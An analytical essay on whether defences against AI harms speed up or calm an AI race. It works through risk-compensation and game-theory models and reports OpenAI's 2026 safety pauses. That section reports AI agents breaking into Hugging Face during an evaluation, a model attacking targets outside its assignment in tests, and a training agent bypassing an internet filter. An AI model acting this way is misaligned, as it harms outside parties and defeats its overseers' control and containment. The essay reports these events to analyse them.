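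Rival AI developers are more like racing drivers than commuters, because going slightly faster may win them the race rather than just save a few minutes. If the comparison holds, better defences would encourage faster AI development, which would offset part of the safety gain but still leave the world safer overall. Even a partial offset counts against the claim that resilience slows a race, because it comes from developers moving faster.

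### A developer who chooses how far to go

*Notes on risk compensation* puts an AI company in the driver's seat. The company decides on a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely it deploys it. Other people have already put in an amount of safety effort, S. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its prospects, or turns out to be safe. Trammell sets the company's payoff from catastrophe at 0 and its payoff from survival at C + k, where k is how much better the company thinks life without the new AI is than catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to make this product as large as possible:

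(chance of survival) × (C + k)

Trammell assumes that survival is certain if capability, C, is 0, and that the chance of survival falls at a constant proportional rate as C rises. Doubling S halves that rate. With suitable units, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S).

The company keeps adding capability as long as the next step raises its payoff by a larger percentage than it lowers its chance of survival. As capability increases, the payoff rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. These rates are equal when C + k = S, so the company picks C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the company builds nothing, because even the first step isn't worth the risk.

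Suppose k is 1. If S is also 1, the company builds nothing and everyone survives. If other people's safety work raises S to 2, the company chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival drops to 0.61. If S rises to 4, it chooses 3 and survival drops to 0.47. Each improvement in safety makes catastrophe more likely, although the company judges itself better off each time.

At first, the company is cautious because what it already has, k, is a large part of what it could lose. As safety work brings bigger rewards within reach, k becomes a small part of the total, and the company takes greater risks. A company for which k is 0, because it considers life without AI as bad as catastrophe, always picks C = S, and its chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Survival would improve as S rose only if the company considered life without AI worse than catastrophe, and such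 a company would take the largest risks of all.

Trammell also explains the result with a shopping analogy. If carrots become cheaper, a shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as nearly interchangeable will buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work means that each unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by less. A company that readily accepts a lower chance of survival for more capability will therefore add so much capability that the chance of survival ends up lower than before the safety work.

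His real-world example is heroin, which he thinks kills fewer people than alcohol largely because its danger puts most people off. He expects that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

The argument depends on safety work being worth more to a company the further it pushes capability, not on the exponential formula. Trammell mentions another curve, on which the first steps of capability carry almost no risk. With k at 0, the probability of survival on that curve stays at two thirds instead of 0.37, but safety work still has no effect on it.

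### When more capability stops being worth having

In the model, a company can always gain from more capability. Trammell considers this unrealistic because, at any given time, there is a limit to what even a reckless developer could usefully do. The table shows the result if capability beyond 3 adds no value, again with k at 1.

| Safety effort S | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
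|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

Without the limit, survival keeps falling towards 0.37, but with it, safety work lowers survival only until the company reaches the limit. After that, the full benefit of further safety work goes to survival. Trammell thinks aircraft followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly, which caused more crashes, but once flying was safe enough to become common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight. Even a pilot with no fear of crashing could save passengers only a few minutes and a little money by being reckless.

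The benefits of recklessness usually tail off gradually, so there is always some room to offset safety gains by taking more risk. Trammell expects that making planes 1 per cent safer would make pilots more careless, but by much less than 1 per cent. NASCAR is the opposite case, because the risk of injury still keeps drivers well below the speed they would choose if they couldn't get hurt.

A law could also impose the limit. If governments forbade capability above 3, the second and third columns would become the last two, and safety work would do far more good. People who worry about risk compensation therefore have a reason to support defences and restrictions together. Buterin also wants both, though mainly because restrictions would give defenders more time.

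### What the model leaves out

The company in Trammell's model has no rivals and only balances its own gains against a shared catastrophe. Trammell notes that risk compensation generally seems to be a bigger concern in arms races and refers readers to other work for the reasons. Models with two competitors, such as the one in *International Races for Risky Technologies*, can show when a rival strengthens the temptation to take more risk. They can also include the fear of losing, which Buterin hopes to reduce and which a single-company model can't capture. Trammell's result therefore doesn't refute Buterin's argument, since it isolates one effect that could be larger or smaller than the one Buterin describes.

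The company also ignores how much other people value what they already have. Suppose that, on the same scale, the company values life without the new AI at 1 and a bystander values it at 10, while both benefit equally from extra capability. With the limit of 3 in place, raising S from 1 to 4 lifts the company's expected payoff from 1 to 1.9 but cuts the bystander's from 10 to 6.1. The bystander's payoff doesn't return to 10 until S passes 11. Moderate defences could leave the public worse off while a developer sincerely believed they were helping everyone.

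In the model, a catastrophe kills the developer too, but lesser harms, such as most AI-enabled crime, would fall on hospitals, shops and strangers. A seat belt protects the driver, who chooses the speed, whereas a hospital's backup system protects patients rather than the developer. If the developer wasn't worrying about those patients, protecting them better gives it no new reason to hurry. This suggests that resilience against ordinary misuse should cause less risk compensation than car safety does, unless courts or regulators make developers pay for the damage.

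Some defences also reduce dangers unrelated to AI. Clean indoor air, for example, would help against flu and natural pandemics. AI developers can't cancel that part of the gain by building faster, because it doesn't depend on their decisions.

The company in Trammell's model knows how well safety work performs, but real developers may not. If safety effort, S, were 2 but the company believed it was 4, then with no limit on capability it would choose a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival would be 0.22 instead of 0.61. Misjudgement matters for resilience because Bengio and colleagues found so little evidence on most resilience measures. A government or company that overrated these measures would take on extra risk without the protection it expected, while one that underrated them would take on less extra risk.

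If a company has already fixed its plans, extra safety work reduces risk until the plans change. Trammell thinks this delay is one reason studies of new safety measures usually find benefits, and that those benefits might shrink later. Drivers, for example, need years to notice that fewer of their friends are getting hurt. A company can also cut its own safety spending when others spend more. Trammell calls this crowding out and leaves it aside, but it would increase compensation.

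He presents the post as a way to think through risk compensation in any field, without claiming that the effect is large for AI. He argues more firmly that rational people can more than cancel a safety improvement, which many readers assume can't happen. He is right, but the car evidence shows that people usually don't do this in practice.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

Trammell guessed in 2024 that compensation in AI was still small and would grow. Systems at the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns weren't holding developers back much, and safety work had little effect on how much capability they released. If AI came to offer enormous benefits along with serious risks, developers would hold back more, and each improvement in safety would lead them to release more of what they had withheld.

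Company rules are supposed to make developers hold back. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to deploy a model it rates "High" only once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a model it rates "Critical", the company must also have such safeguards during development.

In theory, a rule of this kind leads to complete risk compensation. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of disaster. In Trammell's formula, survival stays at 0.99 as long as capability is about a hundredth of safety effort, so doubling safety effort lets the company release twice the capability at the same risk. The rule has the considerable benefit of keeping survival from falling to 0.47. But a company already at its limit would use better safeguards to release more capability, and would be no safer. Real frameworks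 rely on judgement rather than a single number, so it is hard to tell how closely any company follows this pattern.

OpenAI kept releasing models as its ratings of their cybersecurity risk rose. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time OpenAI had done so at a launch. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would be Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls.

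OpenAI showed more restraint on 18 August, when it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began the release two days later.

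OpenAI offered Astra to selected organisations before paying ChatGPT users, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through the software they depended on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for models without their filters, so they suggest that the underlying danger had grown, but they don't show whether the released Astra, with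 its filters on, was riskier than its predecessor.

OpenAI then held back further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

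These events support the first half of Trammell's conjecture. By September 2026, a leading developer was losing training time and a product launch to safety concerns, so better safeguards could now release capability that was being held back. GPT-6.1 resembles the low end of his model, where a company builds nothing because the risk is too great. A moderate improvement in safeguards could allow a company to release a model it had shelved.

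The second half, that compensation would then be strong, is harder to judge. OpenAI restarted and released once it had stronger controls, as Trammell's model would predict, but a careful company that kept most of the safety gain would have done the same. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know the remaining risk before and after each release, and nobody has published that. OpenAI may also have been responding to critics and regulators as much as to its own estimate of the danger.

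Competition can override such rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had rewritten its safety policy that month and would no longer promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Trammell's model the company stops when the danger outweighs the gain, but a company with a rival close behind may continue.

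None of OpenAI's measures is societal resilience, because filters, access lists and stronger containment act before a dangerous capability reaches the public, while a hospital's backups limit the damage afterwards. OpenAI's conduct supports the claim that a developer releases more when its own safeguards improve. The events of 2026 provide almost no evidence on whether it would also release more because hospitals had improved theirs.

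Better defences could invite riskier development in two ways. A company might count outside defences when it assesses the risk of a release, and a government confident in its defences might regulate companies less strictly. OpenAI plans to loosen Astra's hacking restrictions and widen access through a programme called Daybreak. If it justified a step like that by saying that the world's software was now better protected, that would be direct evidence that developers take more risks when society is more resilient. Waiting for better defences before a release is also roughly what Buterin wants, since he asks for time to check old code before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. The danger is in releasing too much once the defences exist, or in trusting defences that don't work.

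The Hugging Face attack suggests that some outside defences could make developers more cautious. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI might have worked this out without help, but the sequence suggests that Hugging Face's ability to notice an intruder contributed to the restraint that followed.

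Trammell suggests telling decision-makers when a risk is greater than they think, and a defence that detects attacks can provide that information. An air filter that stopped an engineered germ would save lives, but if nobody learned that the germ had escaped, its developer would have no reason to slow down.

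## The case that defence becomes another field of competition

A country's defences may make rival governments feel less safe. Suppose a country makes its power grid almost impossible to hack. Neighbours who fear an attack from it have lost one way of hitting back, so they look for another. When they find one, the first country decides that it was right to worry and spends more.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), worked out when such a spiral is likely and when it isn't.

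### When a defence alarms a rival

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. One test is how much a state must spend to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. Suppose all forces can both attack and defend, and one country spends an extra $100 million on them. If its rival can offset this for half as much, the rival spends $50 million, the first country responds with $25 million, and the spiral soon dies out. If offsetting it takes twice as much, the responses are $200 million and then $400 million, and the spiral never ends.

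The severity of the security dilemma also depends on whether a rival can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so a country that builds one protects itself without threatening anybody, and a neighbour that buys tanks instead reveals something about its plans. The dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and rivals can recognise it as defence, and worst when attack has the advantage and rivals can't tell the two apart. Jervis also argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated would do them little harm, and Buterin expects defences to calm a race for a similar reason.

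Filtered air protects against unidentified germs and cannot be used as a weapon. A very suspicious rival could still object that a country with filtered air everywhere would have less to fear from using a contagious germ, which is a poor weapon partly because it may spread back to the attacker's own people.

It is harder to tell whether vaccine capacity is meant for defence. A factory that can produce a vaccine against any new disease should worry a rival less than a stockpile of vaccine against one rare germ, because the stockpile might mean that its owner plans to release that germ. Some of the equipment for making vaccines can also grow germs, so an inspector learns little about a factory's purpose by visiting it. Vaccines against a new disease arrive after the outbreak has begun, so attackers probably have the advantage in the first weeks.

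Automated flaw-finding is hard to recognise as defensive, because attackers can use the same tools. What a country does with the flaws it finds is easier to interpret. A country that publishes repairs gives up much of its chance to exploit the flaws, while one that finds thousands and repairs only its own systems is building a stockpile it could use to attack others, whatever its intentions. Whether defenders have the advantage is in dispute.

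How threatening counter-propaganda looks to a rival depends a lot on where it happens. Taiwan's Message Checker warns its user and threatens nobody abroad. A government that answers foreign propaganda by broadcasting to the rival's citizens will look like an attacker to that rival. Jervis observed that even states that only want security may interfere in other countries' politics to surround themselves with friendly ideologies. A government that stays in power by controlling what its people read might object to an accurate fact-checking app if its citizens could download it.

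### The quarrel over missile shields

Cold War strategists had this argument about defences against nuclear missiles. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* described the assumption behind the nuclear peace as "offense is good and defense bad". Many strategists feared that missile defences would weaken the threat of retaliation, which in Mazarr's account was the basis of that peace.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. One side then builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. If it waits to be attacked, 900 warheads still get through. If it attacks first, its rival has only 100 left to fire, and the shield stops them all. A modest shield is therefore worth far more to an aggressor than to a country that only wants to defend itself, so a rival can't treat building one as a sign of peaceful intentions. The rival can respond by building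 more warheads or by planning to fire sooner.

Something like this happened in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union placed interceptors around Moscow and the United States, partly in response, began fitting several warheads to each missile. The two countries gave up nationwide missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each only small local ones. President Reagan challenged that bargain in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a far more ambitious shield, partly based in space.

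A year later, in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, the American political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that the superpowers would be safer even if both had perfect defences. While each could destroy the other many times over, a small improvement in either side's weapons changed little, but if both had perfect defences, an improvement that let a few warheads through would be a huge advantage. Each side would therefore work hard to find one and would fear that the other already had. Glaser also expected conventional war to become more likely once nobody feared that it would turn nuclear.

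Glaser's first point could apply to software. Buterin hopes that developers will prove their most important programs secure. If they mostly succeeded, the few remaining flaws would become much more valuable, and governments would compete for them.

The case against missile shields has always had critics. In *Star Wars*, a 1986 panel discussion, George Chapline said he knew of no rigorous argument that an imperfect shield on one side would make nuclear war more likely, and that he would be comfortable if only the United States had one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American think tank, objects that the doctrine against shields assumes every leader will be extremely cautious, and that its supporters now use it to argue for leaving American society vulnerable to China.

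History hasn't settled the matter, because nobody has built a shield that could stop a major attack. But the chapter *Strategic Defenses* (2019) warns that even a limited defence could halt or reverse cuts in nuclear arsenals if it merely appeared able to cancel a rival's deterrent. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response. That is some evidence that defences fuel arms races, though governments also like to blame rivals for weapons they would have wanted anyway.

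### How far the analogy reaches

The missile precedent is most relevant when one side protects itself, is also able to attack, and would otherwise have feared retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of bomb shelters, which cost money immediately but pay off only in a war, so building them signals that a government may be willing to fight. A country that taught its hospitals and banks to run without computers while it was building powerful cyberweapons would send a similar signal, even if it was only worried about criminals.

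Most societal resilience offers much less protection than a missile shield would. A United States with clean air and flawless software would still be exposed to Chinese nuclear missiles, so it couldn't attack China without fearing nuclear retaliation. Resilience would be much more like a missile shield if AI also produced working missile defences, or ways to disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Ordinary resilience matters more in smaller conflicts, where a government considering a cyberattack may expect one in return.

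The analogy doesn't hold for defences that rivals can share. Suppose two rival countries both test sewage for unfamiliar germs and tell each other what they find. Each gets earlier warning of outbreaks that start in the other, and neither becomes better able to attack. If either released a germ, the other's detectors might help trace it. An American warning system whose data the Chinese government could read would make China safer, whereas an American missile shield would make it less safe.

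### Leaving AI projects open to sabotage

MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Mazarr rejects, applies the case against shields to AI. A country has less reason to bid for dominance if it expects rivals to wreck the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are credible because AI projects are easy to damage. A frontier data centre holds billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gives off so much heat that it is hard to bury. Powerful states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years, and security at most AI companies is very lax.

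Defending such a project against sabotage would remove much of the restraint. Suppose a country has a 50 per cent chance of reaching dominance if no one interferes, but sabotage would stop it four times out of five. Its chance falls to 10 per cent, which may not justify the expense and the danger. If it hardens its data centres so that sabotage works only two times in five, its chance rises to 30 per cent. A rival that sees this work under way also has a reason to strike before it is finished.

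For these reasons Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. A state that hardened its project anyway would divert resources from research and give its rivals evidence of hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an "opaque, heavily hardened race" to cause panic. They also want states to inspect each other's projects and agree on which steps would provoke a response. They would treat fully automated AI research, in which AIs design their successors with little human oversight, as grounds for sabotage.

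Mazarr, by contrast, would protect AI projects from attack, comparing them to the missiles a country keeps safe so that it can retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare a project that could dominate the world to preparations for a first strike, and think it should stay vulnerable. Each comparison fits some AI projects, but a foreign government couldn't easily tell which one applies, because the same data centre could run a country's defences and train an AI meant to dominate its rivals.

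The threat of sabotage restrains racers only if they believe it. Mazarr points out that a country could escape it by reaching superintelligence before anyone struck, and a racer who noticed this would have a reason to go faster. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, agrees with Mazarr that AI progress, unlike a nuclear attack, gives rivals no clear trigger for a response. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the proposal doesn't yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no cyberattack has yet taken down the US power grid.

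On balance, the critics' case is stronger. Attacks on a power grid are rare, hostile acts that a government can avoid without giving up anything it needs. But AI research goes on every day, mostly in private companies, and automation increases gradually. Hardening could still matter if the threat is weak, because a government that believes in MAIM might see a rival's new bunkers as a declaration of intent.

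Protecting hospitals and water companies doesn't directly affect the dispute over AI projects, but software security does. If Buterin is right that AI will make important programs nearly impossible to hack, data centres will benefit too, and covert sabotage will get harder. Governments that still wanted to stop a rival would be left with cruder methods, such as blockades and missiles. They would probably use these less often, so the racing country would feel safer, but each attempt would be much more dangerous.

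### Coming second and finishing ahead

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Brian Jackson of RAND gives governments a competitive reason to build resilience. He divides the contest into a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon in which countries use it for years. He expects frequent accidents in the marathon, because companies are connecting unpredictable AI agents to systems already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies adopting AI had mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

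Success in the marathon depends on the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and unrest. In Jackson's illustration, the country that comes second in the sprint gets the technology later but has 5 per cent lower costs because it manages its risks slightly better. It overtakes the winner when total costs are close to total benefits. Jackson uses only notional curves, so the table uses invented numbers to make the conditions clearer. It assumes that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner starts five years earlier.

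| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 105 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 105 | −5 | 0.25 | At once |

A small edge in resilience matters a great deal if AI is barely worth its costs, but hardly at all if AI is very profitable. In the last row, the winner loses money from the first day and would have been better off without the technology. Jackson says that costs so far have been modest and have mostly fallen on whoever caused them, which suggests that the upper rows are closer to the present. He also says a runner-up might catch up sooner because it can learn from the winner's mistakes, and because the winner may have large debts from the sprint, on which the United States alone already spends hundreds of billions of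 dollars a year.

Anyone who accepts this has less reason to rush. If a careful country can come second and still end up better off, the gap between winning and losing is smaller than it looks, and might even be negative. But Jackson leaves out the futures that frighten racers most, in which the winner gains a massive and lasting advantage. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the prize as the world itself, and thinks that both Washington and Beijing will race even when they know the technology is unsafe. A government that shares this view won't be reassured by the prospect of less harm from accidents in the marathon.

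Jackson recommends resilience as a source of national advantage. He notes that neither the US AI Action Plan nor China's current plans treat managing AI risks as such a source, and considers this a missed opportunity. He writes that countries could "armor" themselves against AI accidents in competing nations and thereby gain on those nations.

In the third row of the table, the runner-up overtakes because its costs are 90.25 and the winner's are 95. If it shared its methods and the winner's costs also fell to 90.25, both would gain 9.75 a year and the runner-up would never catch up. The two countries together would be better off, but a government that had invested in resilience to overtake the winner would have a reason to keep its best methods secret, and the winner would have a reason to steal them.

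Even so, a contest to have the most resilient hospitals is much safer than a contest to build the strongest AI. Jackson thinks it would work against any race to cut corners on safety. He also thinks resilience needn't slow AI development, because most measures concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. That makes his plan easier for a competitive government to accept, but it also means a government could follow all his advice without slowing down, and compete in both contests at once. He says himself that resilience hedges against the risks of advanced AI and so supports "national racing" towards it.

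### Defences that rivals can share

Publishing a defence should remove most of this competition by taking away the advantage of having it alone, but only if rivals can copy the defence and copying it doesn't give them a weapon. Designs for air filters and methods for spotting new diseases meet both conditions, while a tool that finds software flaws meets only the first. Governments can partly avoid this problem by sharing the repairs and keeping the tool to themselves, since a rival can install a repair without learning how to find the next flaw.

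Rivals also have to believe an offer to share a defence. Reagan proposed to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union, but at Reykjavik in 1986 Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the Americans wouldn't even share their dairy equipment. A defence that is already public avoids this problem because rivals don't have to trust a promise.

Self-interest sometimes favours sharing as well. Jackson notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, scholars worried that companies wouldn't pay for protection if harm could still reach them through a less careful neighbour. Countries face the same problem when AI accidents spread across borders. Accidents spread the most in Jackson's worst futures, so a country that kept its methods secret would suffer more from its rivals' accidents. It might still choose secrecy if it expected its rivals to suffer even more.

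Some defences are hard to share because they are also weapons. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons built so that they can fire only in response to an attack. A rival could then tell from the design that they were defensive, which would ease Jervis's dilemma. But the weapon would need a reliable way to recognise an attack, and nobody has shown how to build one. A foreign government would also have to be sure that no version existed without this restriction. Patell and Guest cite the locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons as a partial precedent, although these restrain individuals and leave the armed forces as a whole free to fire.

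Sharing defences doesn't help where restraint depends on vulnerability. If the United States and China swapped their best methods for protecting data centres, neither would gain on the other, but both would be freer to race without fear of sabotage. Anyone who thinks MAIM is all that prevents a reckless race should oppose the exchange, while Mazarr should welcome it.

Even a published software patch doesn't help everyone equally. Attackers can compare the old program with the new one, find the flaw the patch fixed, and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. A country whose hospitals take months to install patches may be in more danger just after a patch is published than just before. Warning rivals' hospitals and power companies privately before publishing would reduce that danger, but it would also give a competitor a few weeks with a list of working attacks.

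## Which payoff a defence changes

Buterin expects defences to make coming second less bad, while in Trammell's model a lone developer builds further as failure becomes less likely. A model with two competitors can include both effects and how each side responds to the other.

### Two countries and one prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

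The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff A, which includes new markets, influence over standards and military advantage. The other gets B, the benefit of adopting AGI once its rival has built it. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

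If both countries are cautious and one accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. This raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers it by c. If the gain exceeds c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries accelerate, although both would have done better by holding back.

If c exceeds the gain, neither country wants to accelerate alone, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur c anyway and can improve its odds by accelerating too. RAND calls this a coordination game. It is also called an assurance game, because each side will be cautious if it is sure the other will be.

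Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could cooperate if they agreed that the danger outweighs the advantage of coming first and each could check what the other was doing. Resilience can affect both sides of that comparison by raising B and lowering c, and in RAND's model a large c holds the countries back.

### A worked example

The following example simplifies RAND's model and uses invented numbers. In RAND's model, both countries suffer harm c if either rushes, even when the cautious one builds the AI first, but in this example they suffer it only if the first AI was rushed. The variable p is the chance that a country builds the AI first when it alone rushes.

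| Choices | Average payoff to the side named first |
|---|---|
| Cautious against cautious | (A + B)/2 |
| Rushing against cautious | pA + (1 − p)B − pc |
| Cautious against rushing | (1 − p)A + pB − pc |
| Rushing against rushing | (A + B)/2 − c |

Against a cautious rival, rushing raises the chance of coming first by p − ½, which is worth (p − ½)(A − B). It also brings an expected harm of pc. So rushing pays when

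(A − B)/c > p/(p − ½)

Against a rushing rival, the gain is the same but the extra harm is smaller. The rival would probably have won with a rushed AI anyway, so joining in raises the chance of harm only from p to 1. Rushing pays when

(A − B)/c > (1 − p)/(p − ½)

If p is 0.8, these thresholds are 2.67 and 0.67. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the winner–loser gap, A − B, is more than 2.67 times the shared harm, c, and an assurance game when it is between 0.67 and 2.67 times the harm. Below 0.67, each country does better to be cautious even if its rival rushes. RAND's version has no range where this happens, because a cautious country in that version can't prevent the harm by winning.

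Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and c is 2, so the gap is four times the harm. In each cell below, country 1's payoff comes first.

| No added defences | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is cautious | 6, 6 | 2, 6.8 |
| Country 1 rushes | 6.8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. Now suppose both countries build defences that make coming second worth 5.

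| Second place worth 5 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is cautious | 7.5, 7.5 | 4.4, 7.4 |
| Country 1 rushes | 7.4, 4.4 | 5.5, 5.5 |

The gap is now 2.5 times the harm, and a country that trusts its rival to be cautious has no reason to rush. This is the effect Buterin hopes for. But suppose the same defences also halve the shared harm, to 1.

| Second place worth 5, harm halved | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 rushes |
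|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is cautious | 7.5, 7.5 | 5.2, 8.2 |
| Country 1 rushes | 8.2, 5.2 | 6.5, 6.5 |

The gap is five times the harm, and the prisoner's dilemma is back. Both countries rush, as they did without defences.

A defence therefore weakens the incentive to rush only if it shrinks the gap between winner and loser by a larger percentage than it shrinks the shared harm. Here the gap fell by 37.5 per cent and the harm by 50 per cent, so the incentive grew stronger. With the same fall in the gap, a fall in the harm of just over 6 per cent would have been enough to bring the dilemma back. A defence can also meet this condition and still leave both countries rushing, if the ratio of the gap to the harm stays above the threshold. For example, raising the payoff for second place from 2 to 4 without changing the harm would leave the gap at three times the harm, so both would still rush.

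The revived race is less bad than the old one. Both countries now get 6.5 from rushing instead of 4, and 6.5 is even slightly more than two undefended countries would get from caution. Anyone who judges defences by how people fare, rather than by how fast AI companies move, could reasonably welcome both. But the defences have to work. If the governments wrongly believe that they have halved the harm, they rush and get 5.5 each, when caution would have given them 7.5.

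### How much trust caution needs

In the table where only second place improves, caution beats rushing by only 0.1 against a cautious rival and loses by 1.1 against a rushing one. A country should therefore be cautious only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that its rival will be too. With the harm fixed at 2, the required confidence drops quickly as second place gets better.

| Value of coming second | Gap divided by harm | Confidence needed in a cautious rival |
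|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | No confidence is enough |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92 per cent |
| 6 | 2 | 67 per cent |
| 7 | 1.5 | 42 per cent |
| 8 | 1 | 17 per cent |
| 9 | 0.5 | None |

Defences can therefore remain useful well after the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to reach 92 per cent confidence about a rival's AI programme, but they might reach 42 per cent.

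The results also depend on p, the chance that a country rushing alone comes first, which defences hardly affect. If p were only 60 per cent, the threshold would rise from 2.67 to 6, and the two countries would be in an assurance game even without defences. If p were more than about 83 per cent, raising the payoff for second place to 5 would no longer end the dilemma. But when the gap is less than twice the harm, mutual caution is stable for any value of p.

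### Which defences shrink which payoff

A defence's effect on the pull to rush depends on whether the danger it removes makes up a larger share of the winner–loser gap or of the shared harm. Engineered germs probably make up a larger share of the harm, since terrorists or an AI that had escaped control might use them, while a government with the world's best AI has better ways to dominate a rival. Suppose germs account for half of a harm of 2 but only an eighth of a gap of 8. If clean indoor air halves the germ portion of each, the harm falls to 1.5 and the gap to 7.5, so the gap goes from four times the harm to five times. In this example, clean air would save many lives but slightly strengthen the pull to rush.

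Software defences are harder to classify. A winning government could use cyberattacks to shut down a rival's power grid or read its officials' messages without starting a war, so these attacks may account for a large part of the gap. A runaway AI would probably use them too. If cyberattacks account for 3 of the gap and 0.5 of the harm, a defence that halves both parts reduces the gap from 8 to 6.5 and the harm from 2 to 1.75, which slightly weakens the incentive to rush.

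The table sorts some defences by guesswork of this kind. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Defence | Winner–loser gap | Shared harm | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that a rival's AI can't find or disable | Much smaller | Hardly changes | Calms it |
| Personal AI that helps people see through foreign propaganda | Somewhat smaller | Slightly smaller | Probably calms it |
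| Repair of software flaws across a whole country | Much smaller | Much smaller | Could go either way |
| Clean indoor air | Slightly smaller | Much smaller | Probably speeds it up |
| Alarms for runaway AI agents and practice at shutting them down | Hardly changes | Much smaller | Speeds it up |

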